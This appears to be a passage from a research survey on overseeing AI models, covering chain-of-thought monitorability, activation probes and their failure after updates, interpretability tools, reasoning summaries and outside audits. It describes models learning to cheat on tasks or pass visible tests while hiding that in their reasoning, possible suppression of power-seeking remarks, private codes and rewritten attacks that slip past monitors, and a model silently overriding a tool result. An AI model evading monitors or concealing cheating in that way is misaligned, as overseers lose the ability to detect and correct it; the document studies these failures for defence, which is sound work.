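- It measured monitorability across the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the much-discussed case, GPT-5.4 Thinking.
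- It ran experiments that put pressure on chains of thought. In all but one, the pressure reached more samples than in any released model, and the properties it tracked did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed that the accident was unlikely to have done serious harm, and said the evidence removed about 80% of its extra concern. It is still unsure about rare events. Two graders with slightly different prompts might easily disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison might not detect a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning.

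Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those. The penalized trajectories would be 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 15 in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the model would still be trained on about 150 million tokens to stop mentioning such goals. The rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would look the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share the reason. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed such mentions at roughly 3%.

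A model changed in this way would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because the plan would need reasoning. But its developers would no longer see the stray remarks that might have warned them earlier.

### Grading only the output

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders only partly protects it, because habits rewarded in the answers can carry over into the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* credits this point to Drori and colleagues' *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025). If graders penalize any reply that mentions how likely a passenger is to complain, the airline's agent may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, while still acting on it.

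Redwood Research thinks this spillover, and the copying of habits from earlier models, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It warns outside activists and company staff against focusing too much on whether a grader saw the reasoning. The advice seems right, although a company can check whether it followed a rule against showing reasoning to graders, while there is no equally simple test for spillover.

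### Rewards that differ from the task

Even a grader that sees only outputs may reward the wrong ones. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* deliberately created this situation in three tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer within a word limit | Going over the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's |
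| Coding | Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but failing at least one |

Three open models were each trained twice from the same starting point, once with the correct reward and once with the faulty one. With the faulty reward, they cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought caught only 18% of the cheating.

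For the main score, as in the Ouro tests, the monitor needs to flag only the share of cases that the change must have caused, but here false alarms also lower the score. A perfect monitor scores 1, and the average was 0.13.

The models kept reasoning about the task in the prompt. On the length task, they discussed how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times the permitted number of words. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09. It made no difference on the judging task because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

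Something similar could happen at the refunds desk. Suppose the airline tells its agent to apply the fare rules fairly, but rewards it in training whenever a chat ends without a refund. The agent might learn to refuse refunds more often while still discussing the fare rules in its chain of thought.

The word "degrades" in the title is a little strong, because the original models rarely cheated and so had no informative reasoning about cheating to lose. The experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat without learning to write about it. The experiment's rewards contradicted the task on every example, which makes them much worse than most real mistakes. But the contradiction doesn't seem to be the cause, since the average score on the length task barely changed (0.21 to 0.19) when the prompt no longer included the word limit.

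The remedy in the same work uses information the developer already has. After a first training run, a language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. In a second run, half the attempts have this description in the prompt, but the model learns to produce the successful ones without it, which requires it to state the aim in its own reasoning. The monitor caught 85% of the cheating, up from 18%, and the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

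The models still cheated in 79% of attempts, so the method mostly makes cheating visible rather than preventing it. It also caused false alarms on the judging task, where the monitor flagged correctly trained models that described their reward. The method also relies on another model to identify what the reward favours. That was easy when the faulty reward applied to every example, but it could be much harder if the reward went wrong once in a thousand cases.

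Some omissions from written reasoning can be explained without training pressure. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used medical cases so hard that the models had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They compared the models' success rates with and without a particular fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the models almost never mentioned this influence in their reasoning.

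Bürger and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the model may need to write out one part of a problem but can use another part without writing it out. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in its chain of thought, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. They expect reasoning to become reliably monitorable only when the model needs many consecutive passes to process the factor influencing its answer. If they are right, a task's need for a long chain of thought is weaker evidence than it seems that an operator can monitor the reasoning.

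### Probes after an update

Training also changes the activations, so a probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next. For example, an airline could build a bereavement probe in March and find in June that its supplier had since updated the model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and requests that call for a refusal, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

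*Quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused big drops in probe performance in at most 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused them in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning on top of a quantised model caused them in 54%. Across all the updates, 57% of the privacy probes had a big drop, compared with 8% of the refusal probes.

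The information had mostly survived, since new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. It had moved away from the direction that the old probe measured. Duan therefore ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map R from the new activations h′ to the old ones h. In its simplest form, this means choosing R to minimise

Σₓ ‖R·h′(x) − h(x)‖²

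The old probe then takes R·h′ as input and needs no new labels. This repaired all 111 stale probes in the repair test, where a probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70.

But a deployed probe needs more than a good AUC, because the operator also has to choose a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds fixed while the model changed. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 of their main comparisons, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

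AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when an update raises every score equally, even though a fixed threshold then flags more harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new harmless average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. An airline with 10,000 ordinary chats a day would see its false alarms rise from 100 to about 1,500.

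The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of the first 9 comparisons. In the other 9, it doubled in 2 and fell by at least half in 1, which would let more harmful prompts through. The two groups differed in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so we can't tell from them which kinds of update are safe. An operator can correct the rate with little work by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's repair didn't do this reliably. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate stayed well off target in every case that Shire and Kim tried. An operator may therefore need to reset the threshold after realigning the probe, and the same caution applies to the probes that carried over from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma.

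The position a probe reads from may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on base models to detect information about a text's authorship, then tested them on the finished versions of the same models. The probes performed almost as well when they read from the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes trained on the finished model did worse than the equivalent probes on the base model in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. Post-training seems to have left the information in place and changed how the model uses it. This might partly explain why Duan's probes, which read the last token of the prompt, were so fragile, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and in the type of training.

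Shire and Kim describe another study, submitted at about the same time as theirs, that followed probes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between old and freshly trained probes appeared after the supervised stage.

A probe can also fail because a model was trained against it. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a frozen probe shifted their activations across its decision boundary but stayed largely harmful, and the harmful content remained just as present in their activations.

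A working probe also does not show that a concept still has the same effect in the model. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The bereavement probe might still detect bereaved passengers perfectly after an update that made the agent treat them differently.

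### Sparse autoencoders after an update

Further training can undo more work in a sparse autoencoder than in a probe, because an autoencoder contains thousands of features and people have named many of them. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders under harsh conditions, training two small models for five generations, each time only on text that the previous generation had written. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on equal amounts of real text. Autoencoders fitted to the original models reconstructed the activations less and less accurately over the generations, and accuracy fell more than it did with real text.

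Training the autoencoder further on each new generation largely fixed its reconstructions, but in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, it didn't fix the individual features. Performance recovered for a classifier that could use all the features, but stayed worse than before for one limited to the best few. The information was still there, but it was spread over more features.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. Let the columns of W be its feature directions, and let Q be a rotation. The rotated directions W′ = WQ rebuild every activation exactly as well, because

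W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

But the features have changed. Suppose a bereaved passenger's message gave the "bereavement" feature a value of 1 and a neighbouring feature a value of 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both could be 0.71. An auditor who looked only at the "bereavement" feature would see a weaker signal that also responded to whatever else was now mixed in. A real autoencoder's sparsity penalty discourages such mixing, so the algebra shows only that it is possible. In the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the results for individual features varied with the layer and the measure.

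Few developers would train a model five times over on only its predecessor's output. By the end, Pythia also predicted real text far worse than its control, with 2.13 times the perplexity. Evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is more encouraging. *SAEPO* (2026) fitted an autoencoder to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and ran the same maths and code through the model before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 features most often active before, between 94.3% and 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. However, a feature can be active as often as before but mean something else, and the features an auditor cares about most, such as those that indicate deception, may be active too rarely to be in the top 1,000.

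*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the overlap is so high. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on maths problems substantially changed only about ten features, mostly in late layers and mostly related to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the markers around an answer. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its score under strict marking from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Much of the improvement evidently came from presenting answers in the format the grader required. Du and colleagues fitted their autoencoder to activations from every stage of training at once, so their study can't show whether one fitted before training would still work afterwards.

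Reinforcement learning changed the internal features of these small models only slightly, even though it can make written reasoning much less informative. Frontier companies use far more reinforcement learning, and nobody has published the same comparison at that scale.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

A developer can also train for readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a reward for reasoning that tells a reader something about the output. For a prompt x, a chain of thought z and the output o that followed it, the reward is

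r = (1/|o|) · [ ln π(o|x,z) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(o|x,zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the output, |o| is the output's length, and z₁ to zₙ are the chains of thought the model wrote for the same prompt, including z. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the refusal were equally likely after all four, the part in brackets would be zero, because the reasoning would make no difference.

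A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which "the weather is fine" means it will refuse. To discourage this, the method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

In the model that had learned to write less, the extra training recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions, 42% on general knowledge and 24% on maths, while keeping between 72% and 82% of the savings in length. A second model had learned to pass visible coding tests while concealing that its code failed hidden ones. After the extra training, a monitor caught 37.4% of its cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the share of cheating caught to just 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

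The monitor still missed most of the cheating. The reward also gives nothing for explaining a decision that is already settled. If the airline's agent would refuse a certain passenger whatever it wrote, an honest explanation would earn no more reward than an empty one.

### Building the concepts in

Developers can aim for readable internals in a similar way. A *concept-bottleneck* language model has a layer whose units stand for concepts chosen in advance, and training pushes each unit to match its label. The model must compute its output from that layer. A refund agent might have units for "bereavement", "non-refundable fare" and "deadline passed". An investigator could read their values after a refusal, or set "bereavement" to zero and see whether the decision changed.

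No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to write ordinary text, so a model that can use only the list will write badly. If the designer adds a second, unlabelled channel for everything else, the real reason for a refusal may pass through that channel. The labelled units can also carry information that their labels don't describe. For example, a value of 0.83 instead of 0.81 for "bereavement" could pass information about the passenger's tone to later layers. Such a model is therefore readable only to the extent that its decisions depend on the named concepts in their stated sense, and someone has to measure that extent.

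### Making most of the weights zero

Training a *weight-sparse* transformer doesn't require a list of concepts. In an ordinary, dense model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which nearly all of these connections are missing. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

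They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. They removed parts by freezing each one at its average activation, until removing more would push the error above a fixed level. At the same level of error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

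The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the text, an attention step finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the string ends. The model maintained its performance when everything outside the circuit was turned off, but did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

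Another circuit detects whether a list of brackets is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is better evidence of understanding a circuit than describing it plausibly. But each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they chose those three because the circuits looked simple.

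In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated a version of this work for single weights. A language model looks at where the text predictions change when a weight is set to zero, and writes a rule for when that weight matters. To test the rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule applies. The rule counts as an explanation if this restores at least 75% of the lost performance on new text, and switching the weight on everywhere else restores at most 25%.

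Rules that held up reliably covered 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training stories, such rules covered 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no short explanation of this kind.

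The main obstacle to using sparse models is the computation they require. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. A reply that now costs the airline one cent would cost one to ten dollars with a sparse model. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

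They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, small networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each stage. Training also required the computation to work when it started in one model and switched to the other partway. To test the link, they took a prompt with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's record of the quote type to "single", and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked, but the effect was weaker.

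Both tests used four-layer models. For larger ones, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would save much computation, but the developer would have to decide beforehand which behaviour to explain. The quality of the explanation would also depend on how closely the two models matched on the relevant cases.

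## What can be read once a model is in service, and by whom?

Once a model is in service, how much anyone can inspect depends on who runs the software and what they chose to keep. The software soon overwrites most activations, and the interface returns only some of the text. In a laboratory, by contrast, researchers can run a prompt as often as they like and save every activation.

### Scoring tokens as the model reads them

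A linear probe gives each token a score

s = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the token's activation vector at one chosen layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. If activation vectors had only three numbers, an activation of (0.5, −1, 2), weights of (1, 0.5, 1) and b = −0.5 would give a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. When the combined score for a prompt passes a threshold, the software can block the request or send it for a closer check.

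Reading x, the chosen layer's output, requires a change to the *serving engine*, the software that runs the network for many users at once. Engines normally keep only the keys and values that later tokens need, so someone has to add code that copies x before the engine discards it. Only whoever runs the engine can add this code, which rules out an airline that uses the model through the developer's API, the interface through which other software sends the model requests.

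Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. A probe that reads activation vectors of 8,000 numbers adds about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a second model with 10 billion active parameters would need roughly 10 billion. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every chat with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Their best probes made about as few errors as such a model, at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

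### When prompts get long

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on short prompts because the activations for very long prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a harmful request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of ordinary code.

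The simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all the tokens before applying the sigmoid. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack contributes +5 and every other token contributes −1. In a 300-token prompt, the average is +1, which counts as harmful. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as it would be without the attack.

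An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. But the weights must sum to one, so a huge number of slightly relevant tokens can outweigh a few very relevant ones. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a probe called MultiMax, which uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. Almost no long attacks got past it, but it raised more false alarms, because a very long prompt is likely to contain some harmless token with a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens would trigger at least one 59% of the time.

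The probe they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the token's score and αⱼ is its weight. One odd token has less influence on the result, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall error |
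|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much. The overall error also covers short prompts and conversations, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare. An operator with other priorities might rank the methods differently.

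The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Prompted Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

The best results came from combining the probe with Gemini Flash in a *cascade* with two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash judges the ones in between. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work on Gemini.

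### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described a tool that, unlike a probe, doesn't need someone to choose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector and writes a passage about it. The *reconstructor* reads only the passage and tries to rebuild the vector. Their success is the share of the variation in the activations that the passages preserve:

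FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average over many activations, and E means an average over the test cases. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A passage can score well without making sense to people. A pair of models could use ordinary English as a code, which is why Redwood's rule for readable text excludes arrangements like this one. To discourage codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text. They later paraphrased the passages, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the pair seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

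During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the interpretability tool helped explain why the model sometimes ignored its own tools. In one case, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The passages from the interpretability tool suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the code tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this account. An airline would want the same check if its agent ignored a booking tool that returned "refundable".

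The passages often contain false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one passage named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could test this only for claims about the input, because claims about what the model believes can't be checked directly. For those, they tested whether the tool reported suspicion of being in a test more often when the model was in one. It did, and it flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding chats, both of which were about designing evaluations.

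These tools suit audits better than live traffic, partly because they take a lot of compute. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and writes a whole passage for each activation. If a passage has 200 tokens, explaining every token of a 300-token reply takes 60,000 tokens. Auditors can sample instead. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens per transcript when they looked for awareness of testing. Auditors can also take a day to check what a passage suggests, whereas a live filter has to act on it immediately, even though some of its details are probably wrong.

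The tool seems to help auditors. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool found the root cause more effectively than agents without it, even when they had no access to the training data that caused the misalignment.

### Recovering a case afterwards

Suppose the passenger complains a month later, and the investigator wants the activations behind the refusal. If the operator saved every token the model read and wrote, the investigator can recompute the activations for all positions by running the whole text through the network in one pass, without repeating the random draws. For a 300-token reply, storing a large model's layer outputs can take hundreds of megabytes, while storing the tokens takes about a kilobyte.

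The investigator needs the same weights in the same format as the deployed model. Operators often serve a quantised copy, so a researcher who examines the full-precision version is studying a slightly different network from the one that answered the passenger. Duan's probes mostly still worked after quantisation, but the small rounding errors it introduces can alter a reply.

*Prefix caching* creates a gap in live monitoring. Thousands of the airline's chats begin with the same system prompt, so the engine computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them. In later chats it skips the rest of the computation for those positions, so a probe that reads layer outputs has nothing to read there. The gap is easy to fill. In an ordinary transformer, later text can't affect the activations of earlier text, so the operator can save the probe's scores for the shared prompt once and reuse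 them. The operator can also run the chat again without the cache.

Reproducing the reply itself is harder. Engines process requests from many customers together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. The effect on the final scores is usually tiny. But if "cannot" and "can" have nearly equal scores, it may change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

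Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top token, doesn't solve this problem. In rare cases, a refund decision could still depend on how busy the service was, because load affects the batch size, which can change the order in which the engine adds numbers. An engine can keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, but this usually makes it slower.

Routing can have a much larger effect. If the router sent the chat to the small model, activations from the large one are the wrong evidence. The model name in the log may not identify which version ran, because providers sometimes change the version behind a name. The operator has to record the exact version.

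For a model that its developer hosts, the saved text must also include the chain of thought. The airline usually doesn't have it.

### What the interface passes on

A provider can pass on a model's raw reasoning, a summary of it or nothing. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude 4 models return a summary by default. An airline that keeps its settings when it moves from a Claude 4 model to a newer one could therefore lose its summaries without noticing.

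OpenAI also provides summaries of its hosted models' reasoning, but they are sometimes missing. Developers complained about this in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. According to a reply giving OpenAI's internal status, this was expected behaviour for o3 under some conditions, particularly when a request included tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of the summary settings had stopped returning anything. The missing o3 summaries are a problem for anyone investigating an agent, because agents use tools for most of what they do.

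Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in its developer tools in May 2025, so the largest American providers now have similar arrangements.

An application may still receive the full reasoning in a form it can't read. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how providers send an encrypted copy of the raw text to the application, which passes it back on later turns. The airline could have the complete reasoning behind a refusal on its own server but be unable to read it without the provider's help.

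For the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that whoever hosts the model return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it. OpenAI doesn't offer this for its own hosted models. A business that runs gpt-oss itself can also read the activations, if it has the staff and hardware.

### What a summary can lose

A summary can't add information about the reasoning that produced it. Let X be the prompt, Z the raw chain of thought, Y the property a monitor wants to predict, and S a summary that the software makes from X and Z alone. Then

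I(Y;S|X) ≤ I(Y;Z|X)

and the upper limit that Anwar and colleagues proved for a monitor's gain from reading can only stay the same or fall. A real monitor might still do better with the summary, because it is shorter and easier to follow. But summaries keep what takes up most of the reasoning, and a monitor may need something minor.

Suppose the airline's agent writes 2,000 words of reasoning about the fare rules and notes in one line that this passenger seems unlikely to complain. A competent 100-word summary would cover the fare rules and leave out that line. A reader of the summary can't tell whether the model never wrote such a line or the summary omitted it. Scores for monitors that read raw reasoning, such as the scores OpenAI published for Astra, therefore don't apply to a monitor the airline runs on summaries.

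The passenger could ask the agent why it refused, but the model may no longer have its reasoning either. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a design for o3 and o4-mini in which the software discards the reasoning after each turn and keeps the inputs and outputs. The instructions for gpt-oss also call for dropping old reasoning after a final reply. Under either design, the agent's answer, however confident it sounds, is a new guess based on the visible conversation.

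The airline does control how much the model reasons, through OpenAI's effort settings, which range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, reasoning was less informative at lower effort, so an airline that picks a low setting to save money may also leave OpenAI's own monitors with less to read.

### Who can see what

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer that trains a model from the deployer that serves it and the user who sends it requests, because each could defeat oversight in a different way. For example, a deployer could lie about which model it runs, and a user could hide instructions in a prompt. The table shows which signals each party and outside auditors can usually see, assuming that the airline uses a closed model through the developer's API and that everyone is honest.

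| Signal | Developer | Deploying business | Outside auditor | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes, if its engine exposes them | No | Only by special agreement | No |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | At most an encrypted copy | Sometimes, for a limited period | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | Yes | Usually, if it asks | Yes, through the API | If the business shows it |
| System prompt, retrieved passages and tool results | What reaches the model | Yes | If the business shares them | Rarely |
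| Logs of the business's own router and filters | No | Yes, if it kept them | If the business shares them | No |
| Reply the user received | Only if the business didn't change it | Yes | If someone shares it | Yes |

No party in the table can see everything. The developer could find the activations behind a refusal without knowing that the airline's filter had rewritten the reply, and the airline, which would know about the filter, couldn't read the model's reasoning. Privacy also limits what the developer can read, since staff can't freely browse customers' chats. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

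### Reasons for withholding reasoning

In their documentation, Anthropic lists "preventing misuse" as a benefit of summaries, and OpenAI says it exposes reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". This concern is reasonable because a model may work through a dangerous request in some detail before refusing it, and the raw reasoning would then contain details that the reply leaves out.

Developers also have a commercial reason, because a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning, as in distillation. Harmless examples would be useful for this too, so the commercial risk applies even to a chat about a refund, where there is little risk of misuse.

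Hiding the agent's raw reasoning from passengers may even help keep it informative. If passengers could read it, the airline would want it to be polite and free of embarrassing remarks, and the developer would be under pressure to train it that way. Training on the content of reasoning can teach a model to leave things out.

None of these reasons applies strongly to an auditor who has agreed to keep the material confidential. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

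### What auditors saw and the public didn't

One of those evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and whose access has varied a good deal. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days. But its main evidence included information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

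METR's next review shows the difference unpublished material can make. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but redacted nothing.

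Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, even a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring. The examples didn't change the overall verdict, because that rested mostly on what the models couldn't do. As models become more capable, such verdicts will depend more on the safeguards, and therefore on evidence like these examples.

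A company can have good reasons to keep such examples private. A published case of misbehaviour that got past a monitor might show others how to evade it. But the company also has an interest in withholding examples that make its safeguards look weak, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is behind the decision.

Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do the review before Anthropic expanded METR's access. Under the new arrangement, six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

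Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

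METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

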